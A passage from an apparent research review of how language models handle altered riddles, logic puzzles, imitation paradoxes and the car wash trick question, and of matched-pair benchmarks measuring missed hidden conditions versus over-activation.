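Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the genuine riddles and lowest on the altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 10 points, so the average of 50.7% doesn't describe either model well.

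The last column comes from the memorisation check, in which models tried to complete each genuine riddle from its opening words. Every model could recite the echo riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth", but there were others that none could recite. Models that recited more riddles also answered more of the genuine ones correctly.

Fascendini and colleagues then compared recall and accuracy riddle by riddle. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of answering the original correctly were 1.43 times as high, and its odds of answering the altered version correctly were 0.76 times as high. That would raise an 85% chance on the original to 89% and lower a 50% chance on the altered version to 43%. These opposite effects are good evidence that models sometimes recall the original's answer and give it to the altered question, because if the well-remembered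 riddles were simply easier, both chances should have gone up.

Memory probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Qwen3.5 recited only one of the 30 riddles, yet it did 23 points worse on the altered versions. This is not conclusive, because Qwen3.5 closely paraphrased many of the riddles, and a model may know a riddle's answer without being able to recite its text. Remembering a riddle also doesn't have to cause mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still answered 86% of the altered versions correctly.

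### Uneven edits and a leading question

The edits vary a lot in size. Only one word changes when "What do you call a fly without wings?" (a walk) becomes "What do you call a fly with wings?" The altered echo riddle describes something that has a body, speaks with a mouth, hears with ears and feels the wind. The answer is a person, and hardly anything in the text is still puzzling. A solver gets much more warning from the second edit than from the first, but both count the same in the averages.

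A few of the answer keys are also debatable. One riddle is "Railroad Crossing, look out for the cars. Can you spell that without any R's?" The trick is to spell the word "that". The altered version changes the R's to T's, and the expected answer is no, because "that" contains a T. Fascendini and colleagues class this as literal, although it depends on the same wordplay as the original.

Nine of the altered riddles still ask how something is possible. In one, you start with 10 peaches, lose 3 and are left with 7, and the riddle then asks, "How is that possible?" The question wrongly implies that something needs explaining. A model that replies with a trick may be trying to supply that explanation, and it might answer correctly if the question were just "Why?"

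Ten others end with "What am I?" or a similar question, which only asks the solver to identify something. Comparing these with the nine would give some idea of how much the closing question matters, but Fascendini and colleagues report only the average for all 30.

People read the same closing questions and mostly gave plain answers, so the wording does not force anyone to look for a trick. Even if suspecting a trick is rational, a solver can still check the suspicion against the text. The comparison with people is not quite fair, though, because the models saw each question on its own. Half of each person's questions had no trick, so people could learn during the session that a plain answer was sometimes right.

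The models also answered with thinking off and were released by early 2026, so the results may not apply to models released later that year. The best evidence on models with thinking on comes from altered logic puzzles and easy questions that imitate famous paradoxes.

### Altered logic puzzles with thinking on

Malek and colleagues edited 97 well-known logic puzzles to make the answers obvious, and called the results "unpuzzles". One of the originals has 100 closed lockers and 100 people. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third changes the state of every third one, and so on. At the end, 10 lockers are open. The unpuzzle stops after the second person, which leaves 50 open. A Gemini model answered 10 to both versions.

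Four people marked the answers. These are the scores for seven of the ten models:

| Model | Thinking | Original puzzles | Unpuzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 79.4% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | No | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| o1 | Yes | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | Yes | 87.6% | 74.2% |

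The four thinking models did best on the unpuzzles, but they still did worse on these than on the much harder originals. Most of the four were also newer than the other models, so thinking may not be the only reason they did better.

The markers also found leftovers from the original solutions in 38 of o1's 97 answers. Of those, 22 were wrong answers that copied the original solution almost exactly. In one famous problem, Linda is a bright, outspoken woman who cares about social justice, and the question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, but it can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The unpuzzle states that Linda is active in the feminist movement and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the feminist movement. o1 recognised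 the famous problem, explained that adding a condition can never make something more likely, and wrongly chose bank teller.

The scores exaggerate how often models fail on easy puzzles in general. Malek and colleagues told the people who wrote the unpuzzles to check that large models got them wrong, and to try again if the models got them right. Because the puzzles were selected this way, the set is better for comparing models than for estimating a failure rate.

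A similar problem affects the reworded unpuzzles, such as the one that replaces chameleons with football fans. Malek and colleagues had a model write each new version and kept it only if the same model could solve it. They had chosen the unpuzzles themselves partly because models failed them, so scores on the reworded versions would be somewhat higher even if the wording had no effect. GPT-4o, which did not write any of the reworded versions, improved from 33% to 52%, and o3 from 75% to 80%. Memory of the original wording probably explains part of these gains, but the selection makes it hard to say how much.

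The reworded set covers only the 64 puzzles with simple answers. On these, o3 scored 73% on the originals and 75% on the unpuzzles, so the gap between the two had disappeared.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also found that thinking models do better on altered puzzles. Of their 149 variants, o3 solved 59.7% and GPT-4o solved 29.5%. GPT-4o got 48 wrong that o3 solved, while the reverse happened only three times. However, o3 and GPT-4o are different models, though the paper presents this as a comparison of thinking with non-thinking. Gemini 2.5 Pro, their thinking model from Google, led Gemini 2.5 Flash by less, 58.4% to 48.3%.

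Many of these variants are trick questions themselves, so a wrong answer is not necessarily over-activation. In a well-known riddle, a dog crosses a river without a bridge and stays dry because the river is frozen. In one variant, the dog crosses on a hot, rainy day without getting "a single fur wet". Another version of this variant asks whether the river is more likely to be frozen or the dog to be bald. The heat rules out ice, but the new answer, that the dog is bald, is at least as much of a trick as the old one.

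Models can also fail when a problem's logic and difficulty stay the same. Nezhurina et al. (2026), in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, tested versions of simple problems that shared the same structure. Reasoning models did clearly better than other models, but their accuracy still varied strongly between versions.

Some apparent failures are reasonable readings of an unclear question. A 2024 study, *GSM-Symbolic*, added irrelevant details to school maths problems and reported large drops in accuracy. A March 2026 rerun on three models, including Claude Opus 4.6, found that excluding problems where the added detail might affect the calculation made the drop much smaller. According to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, people still share the 2024 results as though they applied to current models.

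### Imitation paradoxes

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) studied whether longer reasoning can make models less accurate. They wrote 812 easy questions that imitate famous paradoxes. The birthday paradox is the surprising fact that in a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday. One question based on this paradox describes a room of n people, gives a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. The expected answer is one, because the text mentions "a room". Google DeepMind once put a question of this kind on a recruitment page to catch applicants using language models.

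Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate when Gema and colleagues made them reason for longer. They typically began by comparing the problem to a famous one, such as the birthday paradox, and then applied that problem's complicated solution. So reasoning does not reliably stop a familiar format from misleading a model, and may give the model more time to work on the wrong problem.

Most of the questions also contained one to seven irrelevant mathematical statements as distractors. These made models less accurate on ordinary counting questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, but they tended to make models, especially o3, more accurate on the imitation paradoxes. Gema and colleagues think the extra text made the famous paradox harder to recognise, so o3 answered the question as written.

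This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the familiar framing caused the errors. But Gema and colleagues could not read o3's reasoning traces, so the only evidence for it is the pattern of scores. Several irrelevant statements in a row might instead make it obvious that the question is about something else.

### Illusions that are not illusions

Models make the same kind of error with pictures. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, altered ten famous optical illusions so that things really were as they looked. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length seem unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In Ullman's version, one line is much longer than the other. He also replaced the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit with a drawing of just a duck.

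Ullman showed the pictures to eight models that can process images. The leading three, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, recognised the real illusions but also described most of the altered pictures as illusions. The other five did poorly on all kinds of picture, so their answers reveal little about this error.

When Ullman added the words "In the following visual illusion" to the questions, the three leading models called all or nearly all of the altered pictures illusions. The added words were false, so part of this result may come from the models relying on the user's description. But even without those words, the models made the same mistake with most of the altered pictures.

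Ullman also made very simple control pictures that were not meant to look like illusions. To his surprise, the leading models sometimes reported illusions in these too. For these pictures, the cue may have been in the question, since people usually ask whether horizontal lines are crooked or straight only when showing someone an illusion. Ullman did not separate the effect of the question from that of the picture. He also used only ten pictures of each type, so his study shows that the error exists but not how common it is.

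### Keeping the logic and changing the format

Researchers can also do the reverse by keeping a puzzle's logic and removing the puzzle format. If the format misleads models, removing it should improve their answers.

Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, collected brainteasers from the puzzle website Braingle. They picked the 30 hardest mathematical ones that they could rewrite, and had o3 turn the stories into concise problems in the style of a mathematics competition. They checked the new versions by hand and corrected six that left out a minor detail. o3, DeepSeek R1 and a smaller Llama model trained on R1's reasoning then tried to solve both versions.

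All three did slightly better on the rewritten versions, but most answers were right both times or wrong both times. Han and colleagues call this an improvement in their results section but conclude that rewriting does not reliably help. With only 30 problems, the conclusion seems safer.

The experiment is only loosely comparable to the altered riddles. The brainteasers are hard because they need a long or clever solution, not because an obvious answer is wrong, so suspecting a trick would do little to help or hurt a model. Rewriting also makes a problem shorter and clearer, which could explain a small improvement on its own. A better test would take riddles whose tricks depend on an unstated condition and describe the same situations in ordinary prose. If models then missed the tricks, the riddle format must have been helping them.

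Changing only the text of a problem can affect some models more than others. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 14 kinds of textual change to problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The frontier models mostly remained accurate, while the accuracy of open-weight models fell by up to 55%.

### Probability problems with surprising answers

In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested models on probability theory, using 50 standard exercises from a university textbook and 20 counterintuitive problems, in which the answer that feels right is wrong. The average score was 0.96 on the standard exercises and 0.59 on the counterintuitive problems, where 1 is perfect. Models that simply preferred surprising answers should have done well on the counterintuitive problems, so this result is evidence against that explanation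 of the altered riddles.

The tests covered models from eight companies, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen 3.5, with thinking on and off. Thinking made little difference to scores on the standard exercises but usually raised them on the counterintuitive ones. GPT-5.4 with thinking scored highest on those, at 0.84. These models did not give surprising answers whenever they could.

The two sets are not matched, and the counterintuitive problems may just be harder, so the difference of 0.37 does not measure the effect of surprise alone. Most counterintuitive problems also ask for a number, which can't be found just by ruling out the obvious one. Models did better when Avena and colleagues gave them answer options, but on some problems they still scored about the same as random guessing.

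Avena and colleagues also reworded all the problems from well-known sources so that models would not recognise them. This may have removed the cue that makes a model look for a surprising answer. In a separate comparison, they gave models famous paradoxes both in their usual form and disguised with a different story. With one exception, models were almost perfect on the usual form, but accuracy fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised one. The effect of recognition may be larger than this, because the stronger models sometimes recognised the disguised problems.

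These results suggest that models tend to give an unusual answer when a question resembles a puzzle that has one, and are more likely to miss a surprising answer when nothing in the wording points to it. This is a narrower claim than a general preference for surprising answers.

One of the disguised problems, based on the Monty Hall problem, helps distinguish a preference for surprising answers from memory of a particular solution. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car behind it. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal an animal and offers a switch. Switching wins two times out of three, though most people think it makes no difference.

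In the new version there are two sheep and a car, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which belongs to a billionaire who would pay a great deal to get it back. The host doesn't know that this sheep is special. He opens one of the other two doors, choosing at random if both hide sheep, and reveals the ordinary sheep. There are three equally likely cases for the contestant's first choice:

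- If it was the valuable sheep, the host could only have revealed the ordinary one. This case has a probability of 1/3.
- If it was the car, the host revealed the ordinary sheep half the time, which gives a probability of 1/6.
- If it was the ordinary sheep, the host could not have revealed it, so this case is impossible.

The chance that the contestant already has the valuable sheep is therefore (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, so staying is better. Several models gave switching as the answer, probably because they had memorized the solution to the famous puzzle. A preference for surprising answers would not explain it, because staying is just as surprising to someone who expects the two doors to be equally good.

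## The car wash question and tests in matched pairs

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin posted four chatbots' answers to a question about washing a car: "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports a count of 943 comments after the post reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

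The car wash question is a trick question without the puzzle format of a story and a closing "How is this possible?" People ask chatbots for this kind of advice every day. The only hint of a catch is that hardly anyone would normally consider driving 50 metres, so a solver might wonder why the person is asking.

### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

Within days, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich) reported a larger test, which gave 53 models the question with no other instructions. Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and explain its choice. Eleven chose driving. Over ten further runs, only five models chose driving every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three Gemini models. Another 15 chose it at least once, and 33 never did. Models that chose walking usually argued that the distance was short and driving would waste fuel.

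Wunderlich also had 10,000 people answer the question, and 71.5% chose driving. Only seven of the models did better than that over ten runs. Some of the people who chose walking probably forgot about the car, but others may have read the question differently. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* mentions complaints on social media that the question is unclear. The question does leave out where the car is, and walking makes sense if the car is already at the car wash. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking there and then driving the car through the wash.

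The models that failed probably knew that a car has to be at the car wash. In Jo's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking 20 times out of 20, but it nearly always corrected itself when Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked. That question was leading, so the model may have needed the hint. Telling the model to state its task before answering also helped, though *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that most of the benefit disappeared when the same instruction was part of a longer prompt.

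### Why "drive" is ambiguous evidence

A model may answer "drive" because it inferred that the car has to be at the car wash, because it learned that driving is the safe answer whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive, or for some unrelated reason. In Wunderlich's first run, Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them would pollute more than driving 50 metres. In each of the next ten runs, it made the same argument but chose walking.

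Sonar's explanation made its mistake obvious, but a model with a habit of recommending driving could still give a good explanation. A better check is a matched control question that changes the errand. Someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card doesn't need the car, so the plain answer, walking, is right. A model that merely favours driving will get this question wrong.

Li and colleagues built their study around such pairs. They have a model answer both versions several times and calculate two rates:

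- p_A is how often the model gives the trick answer when the unstated condition applies ("A" for active).
- p_R is how often it gives the trick answer when the condition doesn't apply ("R" for removed).

So p_A is the model's accuracy on trick questions, 1 − p_A is how often it misses the condition, and p_R is its rate of over-activation. Selectivity is again the difference between the two rates:

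S = p_A − p_R

It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that ignores the condition, whether that model always answers "drive", always answers "walk" or picks at random.

Balanced accuracy, *B*, is the average of a model's accuracy on the trick questions and on the controls. Its accuracy on the controls is 1 − p_R, so

*B* = (p_A + 1 − p_R) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

Subtracting this from p_A shows how far a test made up only of trick questions overstates the model's performance:

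p_A − *B* = (p_A − 1 + p_R) / 2 = [p_R − (1 − p_A)] / 2

The score on trick questions overstates balanced accuracy by half the difference between the over-activation rate and the miss rate. For example, in Li and colleagues' main test, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the trick answer to 100% of the trick questions and 18% of the controls. Its selectivity was 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its balanced accuracy was (1 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.91. It had no misses, so its perfect score on the trick questions overstated its balanced accuracy by 0.18 / 2 = 0.09.

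A test without controls can underestimate a model as well as overestimate it. If a model misses the condition more often than it over-activates, its accuracy on trick questions is lower than its balanced accuracy. If the two errors are equally common, the scores are equal. A small difference between the scores therefore doesn't guarantee good performance. For example, a model that makes each error 40% of the time would score 60% on both measures.

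### Varying the distance

Comparing two versions shows whether a model's answer changes, but not how much the distance and the hidden condition each affect it. To find out, Li and colleagues varied the distance and measured the probabilities that seven open models gave to the words "walk" and "drive". The models had to answer immediately, so the results don't show what they would answer after reasoning.

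The score is the natural logarithm of the probability of "walk" divided by the probability of "drive". It is positive when "walk" is more likely and negative when "drive" is. A score of 2.2 means "walk" is about nine times as likely as "drive". Li and colleagues calculated the score for 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, once for a trip to the car wash and once for a trip to a coffee shop. For the coffee shop, it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

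If the hidden condition determined the answer, the distance to the car wash would not affect the score. A graph of score against distance would be a flat line below zero for the car wash, even if the line for the coffee shop sloped downwards.

In all seven models, the preference for walking to the car wash weakened with distance, much as it did for the coffee shop. The hidden condition lowered the preference for walking by roughly the same amount at every distance, but in six models the drop was too small to outweigh the models' tendency to walk short distances.

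| Model | Score for the coffee shop at 10 m | Score for the car wash at 10 m | Average effect of the hidden condition | Shortest tested distance at which it would drive to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
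| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B was the only model to answer the car wash question correctly at the usual distance of 100 metres. But the hidden condition affected it about as much as it affected Qwen3.5-27B, and far less than it affected Qwen3-4B. It got the right answer because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. On a test with only the car wash question, GPT-OSS-120B would have looked like the only model that understood the problem.

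The same model did less well when the errand was replacing a flat tyre. The hidden condition lowered its score by only 0.5 on average, and its answers favoured walking when the tyre shop was 10 metres away. The answer key for this version is debatable, though, because driving on a flat tyre is a bad idea. Li and colleagues use driving on a flat tyre elsewhere as an example of an action whose preconditions are not met.

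They also report that the car wash and coffee shop curves were closely correlated, at 0.80 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two curves that fall steadily with distance will be correlated. A flat line is also a very strict standard. A sensible person might allow for a small chance that the car is already at the car wash, and would then be more confident about driving 10 kilometres than 10 metres. The stronger evidence is that six models preferred walking at short distances, and that the seventh had little preference to overcome.

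One similar experiment varied the price at a cheaper business that did not offer the necessary service, and another varied how far someone would have to carry a heavy purchase. Most models answered correctly throughout both. The scores still changed with the price or distance, but the hidden condition outweighed them. So a model can answer every question correctly while giving some weight to a detail that should not matter.

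GPT-OSS-120B's results also show how much the procedure matters. In Wunderlich's test, which required the model to explain its choice, it chose driving in only one of ten runs.

### A broader test with 500 prompts

Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) to find out how common such failures are. Its 500 prompts combine four kinds of tempting detail, such as a short distance or a low price, with five kinds of hidden condition. They include 142 trick questions and 141 rewrites without the condition. The rest mostly vary how tempting the detail is or how clearly the prompt states the condition. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times in their own words.

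The models averaged 84.2% on the trick questions. They did worst when an object had to be present, as in the car wash question, averaging 61.5%. Averages for the other four kinds of condition ranged from 81.7% to 93.3%.

The models also did better when the tempting detail was weaker. On 19 scenarios with three versions each, accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest detail to 84.3% with the weakest. This does not mean they noticed the condition more often, because in one weak version the car wash is about two miles away, and many people would drive that far for any errand.

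Average accuracy on the rewrites was 73.9%, and 11 of the 14 models did worse on them than on the trick questions. This suggests over-activation, but the rewrites are poor controls. They differ from the originals by 10.2 words on average, and only 4 of the 100 pairs that Li and colleagues checked met the standard they later set for a minimal edit. The language model that graded the answers was also less reliable on the rewrites, where two human markers agreed with it 75% and 87% of the time, compared with 89% to 97% on the other prompts.

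### One hundred pairs checked by people

Li and colleagues then built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios in closely matched pairs. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. The goal, the question and the two possible answers stay the same. The two versions in each pair differ in length by at most two words.

Language models drafted the scenarios, and people decided which ones to keep. Five raters judged each version of 141 candidates, either choosing the better action or answering "both", "neither" or "it depends". No rater saw two versions of the same scenario in the same round. A scenario passed only if at least four of the five raters agreed on each version and the edit reversed their preference. Two other people also had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

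These checks removed some plausible scenarios, including one that relied on household bleach being unsuitable for a swimming pool, which is not always true. The original car wash scenario, the best-known question of this kind, seems to have been too unclear to pass these strict checks, since its identification number in HOB also appears on the list of scenarios that raters rejected even after a rewrite.

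In July 2026, ten models on their default thinking settings answered each version seven times, choosing between two labelled options. Li and colleagues had registered their main analysis in advance.

| Model | Trick answers to trick questions (p_A) | Trick answers to controls (p_R) | Selectivity (S) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
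| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

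All ten models over-activated more often than they missed the condition, so their accuracy on the trick questions was higher than their balanced accuracy. The gap ranged from 4 points for DeepSeek R1 to 11 for GPT-5.4 and was statistically significant for every model.

The ranking also changed. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the trick questions but fourth in balanced accuracy, while DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second and GPT-5.4 fell from seventh to ninth. The exact order is uncertain because the margins of error for neighbouring models overlap. For selectivity, the 95% interval is 0.74 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.78 to 0.90 for DeepSeek R1. But the gap between either of them and Llama 4 Scout is far too large to be due to chance.

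The errors were consistent. Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave the trick answer to both versions in 19 scenarios, and there were none in which it usually gave the plain answer to both. Llama 4 Scout usually gave the trick answer to both versions in 39 scenarios and the plain answer to both in another 19. A single selectivity figure would not show this difference, because both kinds of error lower it by the same amount.

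Models over-activated with every kind of hidden condition but mostly missed only one kind. These are the averages for the ten models on CORE-100, with the HOB results for comparison:

| Hidden condition | Accuracy on HOB trick questions | Accuracy on CORE-100 trick questions | Over-activation on CORE-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object has to be present | 61.5% | 72.9% | 18.8% |
| The chosen method can't do the job | 91.0% | 92.3% | 20.6% |
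| A precondition is not met | 93.3% | 99.5% | 21.5% |
| The business doesn't offer the service | 83.9% | 99.6% | 21.4% |
| A necessary step or time limit rules it out | 81.7% | 99.7% | 28.0% |

When someone asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. Across the 16 scenarios in which an object had to be present, GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%. Li and colleagues conclude that leading models have not solved the car wash problem. This conclusion is too broad, because Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time on these scenarios, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right 96% of the time.

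Two more versions of each trick question tested whether models needed a reminder. One added a clause stating the condition, such as that the couch was too heavy to carry. The other added an irrelevant clause of similar length, such as that the couch had a grey cover. Compared with the irrelevant clause, stating the condition raised accuracy by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 for GPT-OSS-120B, but by much less for models that rarely missed the condition. The irrelevant clause made almost no difference, so the improvement must have come from the reminder's content.

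Reminders of this kind address misses but not over-activation. General instructions to reason carefully did not reliably help with either problem. In Li and colleagues' main prompting analysis, selectivity improved significantly in only one of the twelve combinations of model and instruction.

### Forced choices, few raters and a famous question

CORE-100 used the same human ratings to choose its scenarios and to measure human performance, so its human figures are not an independent benchmark. A scenario was kept only if no more than one of its five raters disagreed, so the raters' over-activation could not have exceeded 20%, however difficult the original candidates were. Their rate of 10% is therefore a weak standard for judging the models that over-activated 12% to 19% of the time. New raters would be needed to show whether these models do worse than people. The evidence is stronger for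 the five models with rates of 23% to 39%.

The same small group of 22 trained raters took part in every round, and some may have seen revised versions of scenarios they had already judged. They rated the controls as slightly less natural than the trick questions, with averages of 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 in the three rounds, compared with 4.0 to 4.2 for the trick questions. Li and colleagues had planned to require an average of 4 but lowered this to 3, because every scenario that met the other criteria would have failed at 4. An odd-sounding question can suggest a catch, so the wording of the controls may have caused some of the over-activation.

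Making models choose between two options lets a program mark the answers reliably, but it also changes the task. In an ordinary conversation, a model could recommend walking unless the user needs to bring the car, or ask where the car is. Listing the options also draws attention to one the model might not have considered by itself.

An earlier experiment suggests that the balance of errors depends on such details. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tested 14 models in May 2026 on a previous version of the pairs, with a language model marking the answers. Seven models clearly over-activated more often than they missed the condition, five made both errors about equally often, and two missed the condition more often. One of those two, GPT-OSS-120B, missed the condition 31% of the time and over-activated 13% of the time, but on CORE-100 those rates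 were 13% and 24%. Over-activation was common in both experiments, but one test is not enough to show which error a particular model tends to make.

The question's popularity may also have affected later results. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, said that it no longer stumps models because "it's been learned." In a rerun published by Opper, the company behind the 53-model test, one model justified driving by mentioning that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 pass the test. Memory of the viral post probably doesn't explain the earliest successes, though, because Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly ten times out of ten within days of it.

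Matched pairs partly correct for this kind of memory. If a model has only learned to answer "drive" to questions about car washes, it will also do so for the gift card question, and its selectivity will not improve. If it has learned to check whether an object needs to come along, its selectivity should rightly improve. Memory of the viral question is also unlikely to explain most of the over-activation on CORE-100, which was at least as common in scenarios about closed shops, missing services and the like.

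### Larger collections without controls

Other researchers have built larger tests from the car wash question. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to salience bias. They argue that prominent details, especially numbers, lead a model to calculate or compare before checking whether the plan can work.

SaliTrap tests this with 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out but look like ordinary planning problems. For instance, someone wants to carry water with a slotted spoon, or to buy umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. A model passes if it identifies the problem and doesn't go along with the request. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time, and eight passed less than 30% of the time.

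Models did worse on requests that contained more numbers, as the salience account predicts. But these requests may also have been longer or harder in other ways. Li and colleagues' experiments with distance are better evidence that a prominent detail affects the answer, because they changed nothing else in the question.

Wu and colleagues also argue that models often notice the problem and go along with the request anyway. They give a rate of 86.2% for GLM-5.1, but this leaves out every case in which the model noticed the problem and refused. With those cases included, their published figures imply a rate of about 56%. The argument still has good support, because the models usually knew the relevant facts. Wu and colleagues took requests that four models had noticed were impossible but had gone along with, and asked about the underlying facts without the planning problem. The models answered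 correctly more than 90% of the time.

SaliTrap overstates how often models fail in everyday use, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because they selected requests that a strong model failed and rewrote those it passed to make the problem harder to notice. They also included no matched requests that can be carried out, such as carrying water with a ladle, so a model that would wrongly object to such requests loses no points. Instructions to check for problems raised the scores of both models they tested, but without matched requests, readers cannot tell whether the models got better at spotting real problems or just objected more often.

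*BrainBench* (Tang, March 2026) covers a wider range of traps, with 100 questions in 20 categories. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Another asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should search online for help or call the provider. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking on, scored 80.3%, and GPT-4o scored 39.7%. Questions like the rental car one were among the hardest, and the models averaged 40% on them.

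Tang assumes that such questions are trivial for people but did not test any people. Wunderlich's 71.5% suggests that this assumption is too optimistic for at least one category. The results for individual categories are also very uncertain because each category has only five questions. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the reported totals imply only three, or 15 answers per model in each category. Thinking appeared to lower Claude Opus 4.6's score on questions about absent objects by 6.7 points, which is a difference of one answer.

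The low scores on both tests are still good evidence that models miss hidden conditions, since a habit of suspecting a catch would not lead a model to leave the rental car behind. The correct answers are harder to interpret. A model that always advised against the more convenient option would correctly drive to the rental agency and call the internet provider. It would also wrongly drive across the street to return a spare key, and call for help with a broken printer when it could search online. Neither test includes questions like these last two, so a model could rank higher on either test by noticing more hidden conditions or by rejecting the obvious answer more often.

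## Instructions that warn of a trick or ask for more care

A tester can also put the cue in the instructions. The warning "This may be a trick question" makes explicit what a riddle's format implies, and an instruction to check every requirement before answering may have a similar but milder effect. Either can raise a model's score on trick questions without making it better at recognising them.

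### Better judgement or more suspicion

Suppose a model gives the trick answer to 60% of trick questions and to 10% of matched control questions. Two warnings each raise the rate on trick questions to 90%.

| | Trick answers to trick questions | Trick answers to controls | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| First warning | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Second warning | 90% | 40% | 50 points |

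The first warning helps the model distinguish trick questions from ordinary ones, while the second makes it treat every question as a trick. A test without ordinary questions as controls would show the same 30-point improvement for both.

Selectivity is a better guide than accuracy on trick questions, but general suspicion can change it too. Suppose a warning multiplies the odds of a trick answer by four, whatever the question contains. A model that gives trick answers to 30% of trick questions and 2% of ordinary ones moves to about 63% and 8%, so its selectivity doubles from 28 points to 56. A model that starts at 95% and 20% moves to about 99% and 50%, so its selectivity falls from 75 points to 49. The warning made neither model better at recognising tricks. It raised the first model's selectivity because that model was missing most of the tricks, and lowered the second's because that model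 had almost nothing left to gain on trick questions.

### SimpleBench and "the most realistic answer"

SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test with over 200 questions about space and time, social situations, and trick questions, which its makers call "linguistic adversarial robustness". Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. The site's introduction lists Claude Fable just below them, at 81.9%. The makers had struck through that sentence by 21 November 2026, along with the words "Still Surpasses" in the site's claim about human reasoning, apparently because a newer model had caught up.

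The human lead was never well established. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes on its *SimpleBench* results page that the nine people answered only some of the questions. Their 1.8-point lead over Claude Fable equals about four questions out of 213.

Apart from some published examples, the questions are private. An article in Freethink says this is to stop models from memorising the answers. But a model can still learn something about the test from the instructions. According to Epoch AI, the standard prompt describes the model as an expert at reasoning, includes the words "you always pick the most realistic answer", and then instructs it to think step by step. OpenAI's o-series models, which reason anyway, get a version without the step-by-step instruction.

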